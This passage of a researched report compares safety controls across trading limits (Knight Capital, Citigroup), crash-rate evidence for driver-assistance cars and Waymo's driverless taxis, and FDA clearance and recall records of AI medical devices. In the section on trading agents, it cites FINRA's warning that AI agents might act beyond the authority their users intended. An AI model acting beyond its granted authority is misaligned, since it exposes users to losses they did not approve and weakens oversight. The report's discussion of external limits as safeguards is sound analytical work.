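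A system called limit up-limit down has since replaced it and prevents the extreme trades. For the shares of most large companies, trades during most of the day must stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $40, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. If the market stays at one of those limits for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

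Pauses also have drawbacks. On 24 August 2015, a day of heavy selling, trading paused nearly 1,300 times across 471 stocks and funds. Many of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, whose prices are supposed to follow those of the shares they hold. Arbitrage programs cannot keep a fund's price in line with its holdings while trading in either is paused. Exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a pause.

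### The market access rule

A trading pause takes effect only after a price has moved, while the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010 for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Some had been letting customers' computers trade under the broker's identity without such checks.

Under the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), a broker must have controls designed to:

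- stop orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit;
- reject orders whose price or size is outside set ranges, or that look like duplicates;
- stop customers from trading securities they are not allowed to trade; and
- send reports of completed trades immediately to the staff who monitor trading.

With limited exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer with a fast program cannot switch them off to save time. The broker must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

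Suppose a broker gives a customer a limit of $1 million. The customer's program has bought $600,000 of shares that day and has orders for another $250,000 waiting in the market. It now sends an order for 2,000 shares at $90 each, or $180,000. The broker's system adds the three amounts:

$600,000 + $250,000 + $180,000 = $1,030,000

The total is over the limit, so the order never reaches the exchange. An order for 1,600 shares would bring the total to $994,000 and go through. The system has to count waiting orders because a fast program could otherwise send hundreds before the first was filled.

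The same check would probably not have stopped the fund's trade in May 2010, because the fund had a $75 billion portfolio and could afford it. A credit limit blocks orders the customer can't afford, but much smaller orders can still be too big for the market.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes and lost the company more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what went wrong in its order router, a program that received customers' orders and split them into smaller ones for the market:

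1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that counted how many shares it had already traded, which told Power Peg when to stop. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could use a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg.
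4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Knight did not require anyone to check the work.
5. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. With no working count, it kept sending new orders after it had filled the originals.

Knight's router turned 212 small customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

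Knight's staff had chances to stop the failure. From 8:01 a.m. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

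The market access rule had applied to Knight since July 2011, more than a year before the failure. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. It accumulated about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, including shares it had sold without owning, at an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a connected limit of $2 million would have stopped the router in about a second, and one of $100 million in about 40 seconds.

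Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that the firm complied. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The effectiveness of a rule that requires limits therefore depends on the broker's own judgement about where they belong, which makes it resemble the self-certification of cars. Knight paid a $12 million penalty 14 months after the failure, in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The trading loss was nearly 40 times as large and was probably the stronger warning to other brokers.

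### Citigroup's $444 billion order

Almost ten years later, a much larger mistake tested similar controls in London. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the value into the quantity field. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

Citigroup's system displayed 711 warnings in one pop-up window, with only the first 18 lines visible. The trader could override most of them without scrolling down, and did. The next window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The limits that traders could not override, which the FCA calls hard blocks, worked better.

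| Stage | What happened | Left to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Order system | Two hard blocks stopped $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Entry to the trading program | Controls blocked seven orders, worth about $7 billion | $189 billion |
| During trading | Controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion | About $26 billion |
| After 14 minutes | The trader cancelled the rest | Nothing; $1.4 billion already sold |

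An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The damage would have been worse if the trader had not chosen a program that spread the sales over the whole day.

Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the total value of a basket order from 2013, but the London desk had none. London limited each order within the basket to $2 billion, which was too high to catch most of them. The team covering live monitoring that morning escalated none of the 284 alerts it received. Another team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

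The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of UK banks, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

Badly chosen limits are a common fault. In 2016 the SEC fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million over its limits, one of which allowed orders of up to five million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees US brokers, has found firms with unsuitable capital limits and others that relied on a supplier's controls without understanding them. Some were unsure what their limits were, according to FINRA's *Market Access*.

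These cases don't show how often the controls fail, because a blocked order normally leaves no public trace. The controls may stop thousands of errors for each one that gets through. The best evidence that they can work is Citigroup's hard blocks, which stopped more than half of a wildly wrong order after a person had approved it.

### Agents that trade and pay

US regulators have so far applied existing rules to AI agents. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that FINRA's annual report of December 2025 was its first to discuss the risks of agents. The report's *GenAI* section suggests that brokers consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to keep a person in the loop, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. In January 2026 FINRA warned that agents might act beyond the authority their users intended, according to Orrick's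 *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* states that it creates no new requirements and that existing rules apply regardless of the technology.

Attention to trading agents has grown since brokers began offering them to ordinary investors. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that lawmakers questioned the SEC about the practice in July 2026, after Robinhood, a popular trading app, introduced AI trading tools. The Democratic members of a House committee asked about brokers' responsibilities and "the accountability of AI developers", according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. In December FINRA again pressed brokers to tighten their controls on AI, according to Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026).

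The UK's FCA has similarly said it does not plan special rules for AI and will rely on its existing ones, including the algorithmic trading rules that Citigroup broke. In January 2026 it opened a review of AI in retail finance, which covers agents that act for customers.

How well existing limits cover an agent depends on where it trades or pays.

| Where the agent acts | Limit on each order or payment | Who controls the limit |
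|---|---|---|
| US shares, through a retail account | Credit, price and size limits under the market access rule | The broker that sends the order to the market |
| Card payments | The card's credit limit or the account balance, plus any lower limit the cardholder sets | The bank and the cardholder |
| An EU crypto trading platform | The platform must be able to reject orders beyond set prices and volumes | The platform |
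| A decentralised crypto exchange | The balance in the wallet, unless the owner has added a lower limit | The owner |

An agent with a retail account therefore faces the same market limits as a bank's trading program. These limits protect the market and the broker much better than they protect the customer. An agent could lose all of a customer's $20,000 through bad trades of $1,000 each without any order exceeding the limits.

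Payment law has a similar weakness. In the US and the UK, it mainly protects customers against payments they did not authorise, so someone who gives an agent a card and a vague instruction may struggle to show that a bad purchase was unauthorised. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard launched services that give an agent its own payment credentials, and Visa's lets the cardholder set a spending limit. This can cap the loss, but customers have to set the limit themselves, and people in Yan's experiment were reluctant to set rules for an assistant in advance.

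Crypto trading has the widest safety gap. The market access rule covers brokers that reach securities markets, so it does not cover a venue that trades only bitcoin. On a decentralised exchange, code on a blockchain carries out the trade, and there may be no broker. If an agent sends a payment to the wrong address, nobody can reverse it unless the recipient agrees.

### Why the method may not transfer

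Limits work in finance because every order has a price and a quantity, so a computer can calculate the order's value and compare it with a limit in far less than a second. Orders must also reach an exchange through a broker or another exchange member, which can run the check. An agent that works in a mailbox, a hospital's records and a supplier's website has no single point where all its actions can be checked, and there is no common unit for measuring them. A company could limit an agent to 50 emails an hour. This would contain a fault like Knight's, in which a program repeats an action endlessly, but it would not stop one email that sends a patient's records to the wrong person.

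Market losses are also mostly financial, and exchanges can cancel some trades. After Knight's failure, though, they cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight bore the losses on the rest. Nobody can undo an email once the recipient has read it, or medical advice once the patient has acted on it.

Parts of the method also work for agents. A company can cap an agent's spending or limit how many files it may delete in a day. Nannini and colleagues argue that such limits need to be enforced outside the model, and the Citigroup case suggests that a hurried user should not be able to click past them.

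The trading pause is harder to copy. The damage in May 2010 came from many programs reacting to one another, which could happen even if every program stayed within its own limits. An exchange can see all the orders for a stock and stop them together. If thousands of agents running on the same model made the same mistake with different companies' customers, each company would see only its own agent, and there would be no exchange to stop them all.

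## Crash rates of driver-assistance cars and driverless taxis

Driving is the task on which the two routes come closest to competing directly, since driver-assistance cars and driverless taxis operate in the same cities. Crash rates, unlike crash investigations, also account for the trips on which nothing went wrong. But calculating a rate requires both the number of crashes and the miles driven, and for most of these systems at least one of those figures is incomplete or secret.

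### Driver assistance in Nissan and BMW cars

Cars with driver assistance usually also have automatic emergency braking. Anyone who compares them with cars that have neither will credit driver assistance with preventing crashes that the emergency braking prevented. Cicchino (2024) tried to separate the two effects in *Convenience or safety system?*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund.

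Cicchino sorted Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 into four groups for rear-end crashes:

- cars with none of these systems;
- cars with emergency braking;
- cars with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control;
- cars with emergency braking and Nissan's driver assistance, which adds lane centring to the cruise control.

The main comparison for lane departures was with cars that had only lane departure prevention, which steers briefly when the car drifts. Crash data came from police records in 17 states, and mileage from odometer readings. Cicchino counted only crashes that driver assistance might prevent, in which the Rogue hit the vehicle ahead or unintentionally left its lane on an interstate or similar road. The analysis adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender.

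Rogues with emergency braking alone had 49% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with no such system, and those with driver assistance had 62% fewer. To test whether driver assistance caused the larger reduction, Cicchino repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Drivers rarely use the system there, and below 37 mph its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. If the system was preventing crashes, the difference between the two equipped groups should have been smaller on those roads.

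| Crashes of Rogues with driver assistance, compared with Rogues that had only the matching crash-avoidance system | Interstates and similar roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 26% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Leaving the lane | 25% fewer | 31% fewer |

The difference did not shrink, so something else about the cars or their owners probably explains it. Headlights are one possible explanation, because the difference in lane departures was largest in the dark and Rogues with driver assistance were more likely to have better-rated headlights (IIHS, 2024). People who pay extra for driver assistance may also drive differently.

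For BMWs from model years 2013 to 2017, Cicchino could examine only lane-departure crashes, because the cars with driver assistance also had better emergency braking. The cars with driver assistance had 11% fewer of these crashes than cars with lane departure prevention alone, but the uncertainty ranged from 32% fewer to 17% more. Insurance claims for the same Nissan and BMW models showed no extra benefit from driver assistance either.

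The study could have missed a benefit or a harm, because Cicchino knew which cars had the system but not when drivers used it. Many drivers hardly use such systems. In a separate study of General Motors cars with Super Cruise, drivers never used it in 28% of the cars. The Nissan and BMW systems were also early designs, and newer ones may perform better.

Even a very good system of this kind could prevent only a small share of all crashes. In 2021, rear-end crashes and unintentional lane departures on interstates made up 6% of police-recorded US crashes. If drivers used the system for half their interstate miles, it could address about 3% of all recorded crashes.

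### Tesla's safety claims

Tesla can measure the effect better because its cars transmit data about when the system is on. After Tesla opened its Austin taxi service, its finance chief reportedly said that a car using its FSD driver assistance was "10x safer" than a human-driven one. Elon Musk, the chief executive, displayed a chart in which he claimed 85% fewer crashes.

In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims. Their letter, which the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published, draws on a Reuters investigation and lists four faults in Tesla's method:

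- Tesla counted its own crashes if an airbag deployed, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Those figures include many milder crashes.
- It compared its cars with the average US car, which is much older and has fewer safety features.
- It attributed a crash to FSD only if FSD was on at impact or in the previous five seconds. NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds.
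- It relied on data that the cars transmit automatically, so a crash that destroys the transmitter may never enter the count.

The first fault alone can make a fleet look much safer than it is. Suppose two fleets each have 100 tow-away crashes over the same distance, and airbags deploy in 40 of each fleet's crashes. Comparing one fleet's 40 airbag crashes with the other's 100 tow-away crashes gives a 60% reduction, although the fleets have identical crash records.

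Differences in road type can distort crash comparisons in the same way. According to Cicchino, interstates carried 26% of US traffic in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. A system that had no effect on safety but was used only on interstates would appear to cut crashes by about 62% compared with average driving. In 2024, Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for its older Autopilot system to account for freeway driving and found a smaller difference between crash rates with and without Autopilot than Tesla had reported.

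The senators' letter is advocacy, but the four mismatches it describes are real problems, and all would tend to bias the comparison in Tesla's favor. They do not show that FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving. An attentive driver with FSD may well be safer than one without it, but Tesla's figures cannot show by how much.

### What companies must report to NHTSA

Outsiders could test such claims if federal crash data were complete. The data come from NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. It requires much less reporting for driver assistance than for automated driving.

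| | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Report within five days of learning of the crash | A death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same events, and any crash after which a vehicle is towed away |
| Report the following month | Nothing | Damage likely to exceed $1,000, and some cheaper crashes, such as those in which the automated car hit something |

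If a car using driver assistance runs into the back of another car and causes $3,000 of damage, but no airbag deploys and nobody goes to hospital, the carmaker does not have to report the crash. The operator of a driverless taxi would have to report the same crash. NHTSA sets stricter reporting rules for automated driving systems because they do more of the driving.

Carmakers also miss crashes that they should report because many cars do not send full crash data. Ford, for example, at first missed both fatal BlueCruise crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* points out that even owners who contact the carmaker may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* proposes that carmakers able to receive data from their cars be required to identify and report crashes.

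A taxi operator owns and monitors its cars, so it is much less likely to overlook a crash than a maker of driver-assistance cars. The federal database therefore covers driverless taxi crashes more completely than driver-assistance crashes. Since the order does not require companies to report mileage, nobody can calculate crash rates from the database alone. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) uses more than 2,500 of the reports to look for patterns, such as the times of day when crashes cluster.

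Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential:

- the version of the automated system;
- whether the car was operating in the conditions its maker designed the system for;
- the narrative, which describes what happened.

According to the senators, Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds these details. It withheld all three in its reports on two fatal crashes in October 2025 (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). In both crashes, a Tesla with driver assistance on had stopped in a live freeway lane and another vehicle hit it. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths for which the federal records were redacted.

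Redaction prevents outside researchers from working out which crashes the system might have caused, but NHTSA can still investigate defects because it can read the full reports. In April 2026, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to forbid companies from withholding whole narratives and to require them to report their mileage every month.

### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the taxis' crashes, regardless of fault, with a benchmark for human drivers in the same places.

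| Crashes involving | Human benchmark per million miles | Waymo per million miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's count, approximately | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 57 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 79 | 82% |

The expected figures are the human rate multiplied by Waymo's mileage. For serious crashes, that is 0.21 × 271.3, or about 57. Waymo's count of three could be partly luck, since a fleet whose true average was nearly nine could record only three, but nine would still be about 85% fewer than 57. The count could also rise, because Waymo does not put a crash in this category until it has the police report.

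Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of traffic. The comparison depends on three choices.

Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury, but NHTSA estimates that human drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the human benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower than the benchmark instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

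Some streets are more dangerous than others, so the human benchmark depends on where a fleet drives. The injury benchmark is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, and rates also vary within each city. Waymo weights the human rate in each area by the share of its own miles driven there. If a fleet drove 80% of its miles in a district with five injury crashes per million miles and 20% in one with two, its benchmark would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4. Waymo cannot make the same adjustment for time of day because the human mileage data do not separate day from night.

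The benchmark also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles without a human driver. Leaving them out of both sides makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the comparison doesn't measure how safely Waymo drives there.

The taxis also often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure, but this probably explains only a small part of the reduction in injuries. Airbags in a Waymo deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82%. Crashes that injured pedestrians, who are outside the taxi, fell by 93%.

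Waymo has an interest in these results, and its employees helped choose the benchmarks and write the papers behind them. However, scientific journals reviewed the methods, the crash counts come from reports to NHTSA, and Waymo publishes the files needed to repeat the calculation. Readers have to trust Waymo entirely only for the mileage.

### The independent study of Waymo

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked the result for IIHS by removing minor incidents from the automated vehicles' crash total, instead of adding estimated unreported crashes to the human drivers' total.

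The three researchers began with 1,692 federal records of Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that were not real crashes, happened off public roads, involved manual driving or lacked a usable description, which left 736. They read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, and thought 22% might qualify. This method would not work for Tesla's crashes, because the narratives are withheld.

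Waymo cars with no human driver were involved in 64 qualifying crashes over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a rate of 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

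Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, but small errors would not overturn the result. Human drivers would have had about 203 such crashes over the same distance, so the researchers would need to have wrongly dismissed about 139 Waymo crashes to erase the difference.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but that figure is based on about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the percentage substantially.

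The San Francisco figure is far below the 90% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports there. The two figures cover different kinds of crash and different years, but location may also explain some of the difference. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its taxis operate. If those districts are more dangerous, the IIHS method understates Waymo's advantage.

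Lower speed limits could also favour Waymo. About half of its crashes happened on streets with limits of roughly 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, according to 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese news report. If Waymo did more of its driving on slow streets, its crashes would tend to be milder for that reason alone.

The types of crash suggest that the software itself is part of the explanation. Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. A taxi controls its distance from the car ahead but has much less influence over the car behind.

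### What the records show about deaths

Waymo includes deaths in its figure for serious crashes but does not report them separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a reliable comparison. About 41,000 people died on US roads in 2023, and Americans drive around 3.2 trillion miles a year, which gives roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average three or four deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's true rate were half as high, the average would be about two, but two deaths could easily occur by chance at the human rate as well.

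Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Level 4 crash in the federal reports through 2024. This is weak evidence of safety, because Waymo drove only 50 million driverless miles in that period, and human drivers would average less than one death over the same distance.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is some reason to expect fewer deaths, but a company's simulation of past crashes cannot reveal new kinds of fatal mistakes that its own cars might make.

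### Whether the driverless form brings the benefit

The studies do not test whether removing the driver makes a car safer than giving the driver more assistance. Cicchino compared Rogues with other Rogues, mostly on interstates, where drivers use these systems most. Waymo and IIHS compared taxis with all human drivers on city streets. Their comparisons leave out an important part of driving, since interstates and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-recorded crashes, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

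Waymo's taxis also differ from a privately owned Nissan in many ways besides having no driver. They carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, as well as radar and cameras. They drive only in areas that Waymo has mapped, and the company maintains every car. In California, they also needed permits before they could carry the public. Any of these differences could explain part of the low crash rate.

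The cleanest test would compare crash rates for the same cars and software with and without a person at the wheel. Waymo runs both kinds of trip, and 25 of its 89 crashes that people might have reported to the police happened with a human supervisor. But Waymo publishes mileage only for trips without a driver, so outsiders can't calculate the crash rate for supervised trips.

If removing the driver were enough to lower crash rates, other driverless operators should also have low rates, but the evidence from them is weaker. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and ten for Zoox, but neither company published enough mileage to calculate a rate. Among Cruise's reported crashes, 35% were serious enough for a police report, compared with 18% to 19% for other companies. Cruise may have driven less safely or reported fewer minor crashes. Its service ended after California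 suspended its permits, so removing the driver did not guarantee safe operation.

Tesla's taxis would be especially informative because the company also sells driver assistance and relies on cameras. By late July 2026 they had driven only about 380,000 miles without a human driver, according to an Electrek figure relayed by 凤凰网. Over that distance, a fleet would average 1.5 police-reportable crashes at the average human rate in the IIHS study and 0.5 at Waymo's rate. Even a crash-free record would be weak evidence of safety, since a fleet with the human rate would have about a one-in-five chance of no crashes.

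Selection also affects the crash rates of driverless fleets. A responsible company removes the driver only after its software has performed well with one, and companies with bad records may have to close, so fleets that build up hundreds of millions of driverless miles will tend to be safe ones. Waymo's crash rate is strong evidence about Waymo's safety, but it does not predict what would happen if another carmaker removed the driver from a car that still depends on one.

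Removing the driver may still improve safety. A driverless taxi has no driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone, and the company running it cannot rely on one to notice stopped vehicles. To measure the effect, NHTSA would need each company's mileage, separated by road type and by whether a person was supervising.

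## Approval, recall and use records of AI medical devices

Unlike driver assistance in the United States, most medical devices that use AI go through a government review before sale. The FDA's public list of such devices had 1,614 entries on 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Researchers can look up what evidence a maker supplied and whether it later recalled the device, but they cannot calculate failure rates as they can for Waymo's taxis, because no public record shows how many patients each device has examined.

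Few of these devices act alone. Most mark a suspicious area on a scan, move urgent cases up the queue or sharpen an image, and a clinician makes the decision. Their records are therefore better evidence about AI in medicine generally than about autonomy.

### Evidence before clearance

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public documents for all 903 devices on the list at the end of August 2024. They found a clinical performance study, meaning a test of how well the device works in a clinical setting, for 505 devices (55.9%). The documents confirmed that 218 devices (24.1%) had no such study and did not mention one for the other 180 (19.9%).

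About half of the reported studies came with no description of their design. Another 193 were retrospective, which usually means the maker ran the software on old scans with known diagnoses. This measures accuracy cheaply but cannot show how busy clinicians will respond to the software's output. Only 12 devices had a randomised trial.

Tests of whether patients end up healthier are rarer still. A team led by Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers found that only three of 1,357 devices had such a test before clearance, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. A program that measures the size of an organ hardly needs one, but the need is greater for a program that decides which patients a doctor sees first.

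### From bone fractures to breast cancer

The FDA cleared 877 of the 903 devices by comparing them with a predicate, a device already on the market. The Therac-25 reached hospitals by the same route. A newly cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one, so small changes can add up until a device is very different from the one the FDA first examined.

Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced these chains for 98 programs that help radiologists read scans. The 67 programs that sort scans by urgency all descended from one original, and the researchers found no mismatch in what they did. The 25 programs that help with diagnosis descended from two originals, QuantX for breast lesions and OsteoDetect for bone fractures. One of the chains went like this:

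1. In 2018 the FDA authorised OsteoDetect as a new type of device.
2. The maker of Transpara, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms, named OsteoDetect as its predicate.
3. Transpara became the most popular predicate for later programs of this type, most of them for breast cancer and one for prostate cancer.

The maker of a program that detects a collapsed lung claimed it was equivalent to a fracture detector. The maker of a program that looks for heart disease on ultrasound claimed it was equivalent to one that looks for breast lesions.

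These comparisons have some basis, because the programs use similar methods to mark and classify part of an image, and the FDA still examines the maker's data on the new task. But the law requires the new device to be at least as safe and effective as its predicate. If one program misses a tenth of fractures and another misses a tenth of breast cancers, there is no obvious way to decide whether they are equally safe.

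Most AI devices have a predicate for the same part of the body. Among 1,457 AI clearance records, the consultancy Innolitics found 85 (about 6%) in which the predicate was for a different part. In 35, the predicate used a different kind of imaging.

Some predicate chains begin with a device that has no AI. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) reports that more than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 originated from such a device. The share had hardly changed by 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that 50 of 141 predicates in that year's clearances had no AI.

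Almarie and colleagues also found that the typical predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years, which leaves little time for its faults to emerge. Windecker and colleagues point out that FDA rules do not stop a maker from using a device as a predicate even after a voluntary recall.

### The cost of being first

A maker with no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route, but it is slower. In 2024 the median time for AI devices was 372 days by that route and 151 days for those compared with a predicate. Only nine devices took the De Novo route, and some may have taken longer because they were harder to assess.

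In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern found a delay of almost the same length among high-risk devices, such as coronary stents, which need full approval. Stern calculated that the first device of a kind spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in review than later ones. The data cover devices that entered the market between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

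Stern found that the delay in approving the first device of its kind came mainly from uncertainty about the review itself, and that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. The FDA and the maker have to work out which tests the first device should pass, and later applicants can follow the same procedure.

According to Fierce Biotech's *Study*, Stern estimated that the delay cost $6.7 million, on top of the average $94 million it takes to bring a high-risk device to market. Smaller private companies made 14% of the follow-on devices but only 7% of the first ones.

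A company that adds a new function to a device therefore has good reason to present it to the FDA as a variation on something familiar. Doing so saves the company months, and it avoids paying to settle questions whose answers will benefit its competitors. Stern's study did not test whether companies do this, but Almarie and colleagues think shorter reviews probably encourage makers to choose the predicate route.

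Companies have the opposite incentive when they advertise. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared the marketing of 119 devices with their clearance documents and found that 12.6% were advertised as having AI abilities that did not appear in the clearance.

The Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators*, a research brief by Parker Rogers, argues that lighter approval rules can improve product safety as well as speed up innovation. One possible reason is that US law shields makers of fully approved high-risk devices from many injury claims, while makers of other devices are more exposed to lawsuits. The argument is strongest for established types of device, whose hazards the FDA already knows, and weaker for a function that nobody has used on patients before.

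### Two studies of recalls

Under US device law, a recall can mean a software fix or a new warning as well as removing a product from use. Lee, Kramer and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for 950 AI devices. Makers had recalled 60 of them, some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these.

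About 43% of the recall events took place within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared by comparison with a predicate. This suggests that the FDA's review misses faults that appear soon after a device goes on sale. But many of the AI devices were new, so their later recalls had not happened yet, which inflates the early share. Only 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall in their first year, and 8.2% within five years.

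Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and the period in which the FDA cleared the device.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied the 903 devices in Windecker's sample. They added problem reports from the FDA's database and safety notices from 18 European countries, then modelled how long each device stayed on the market before a recall. Their main measure was the hazard ratio. A hazard ratio of 2 for a group of devices means that a device in the group that has not yet been recalled is twice as likely to be recalled in the next week as a similar device outside the group.

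| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices with a recall | 60 of 950 (6.3%) | 43 of 903 (4.8%) |
| Link with missing clinical evidence | Odds 2.8 times as high (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard 1.39 times as high if the documents did not mention whether there was a study (0.84 to 3.52) |
| Strongest link | A publicly traded maker: odds 5.9 times as high (2.4 to 14.6) | Hardware as well as software: hazard 4.45 times as high (1.92 to 10.66) |

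In Ren's sample, makers recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical study, compared with 7.8% of devices without one and 7.2% of devices whose documents did not mention one. This link between clinical evidence and lower recall rates became much weaker once the model adjusted for other differences between devices.

Hardware may explain part of the change. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, such as scanners, but 2.1% of those that were software alone. If makers of scanners are also less likely to run clinical studies, some recalls that appear to result from missing evidence may instead result from mechanical faults. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware. Some recalls of AI devices were unrelated to AI, including one over lubricating grease that left marks on images of the head.

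The two studies use overlapping records, so they are not independent confirmations. In *PROACTIVE-AI*, a model that predicts recalls, the number of patients in a device's clinical trials was the most useful predictor, but the model's developers built it on Lee's data.

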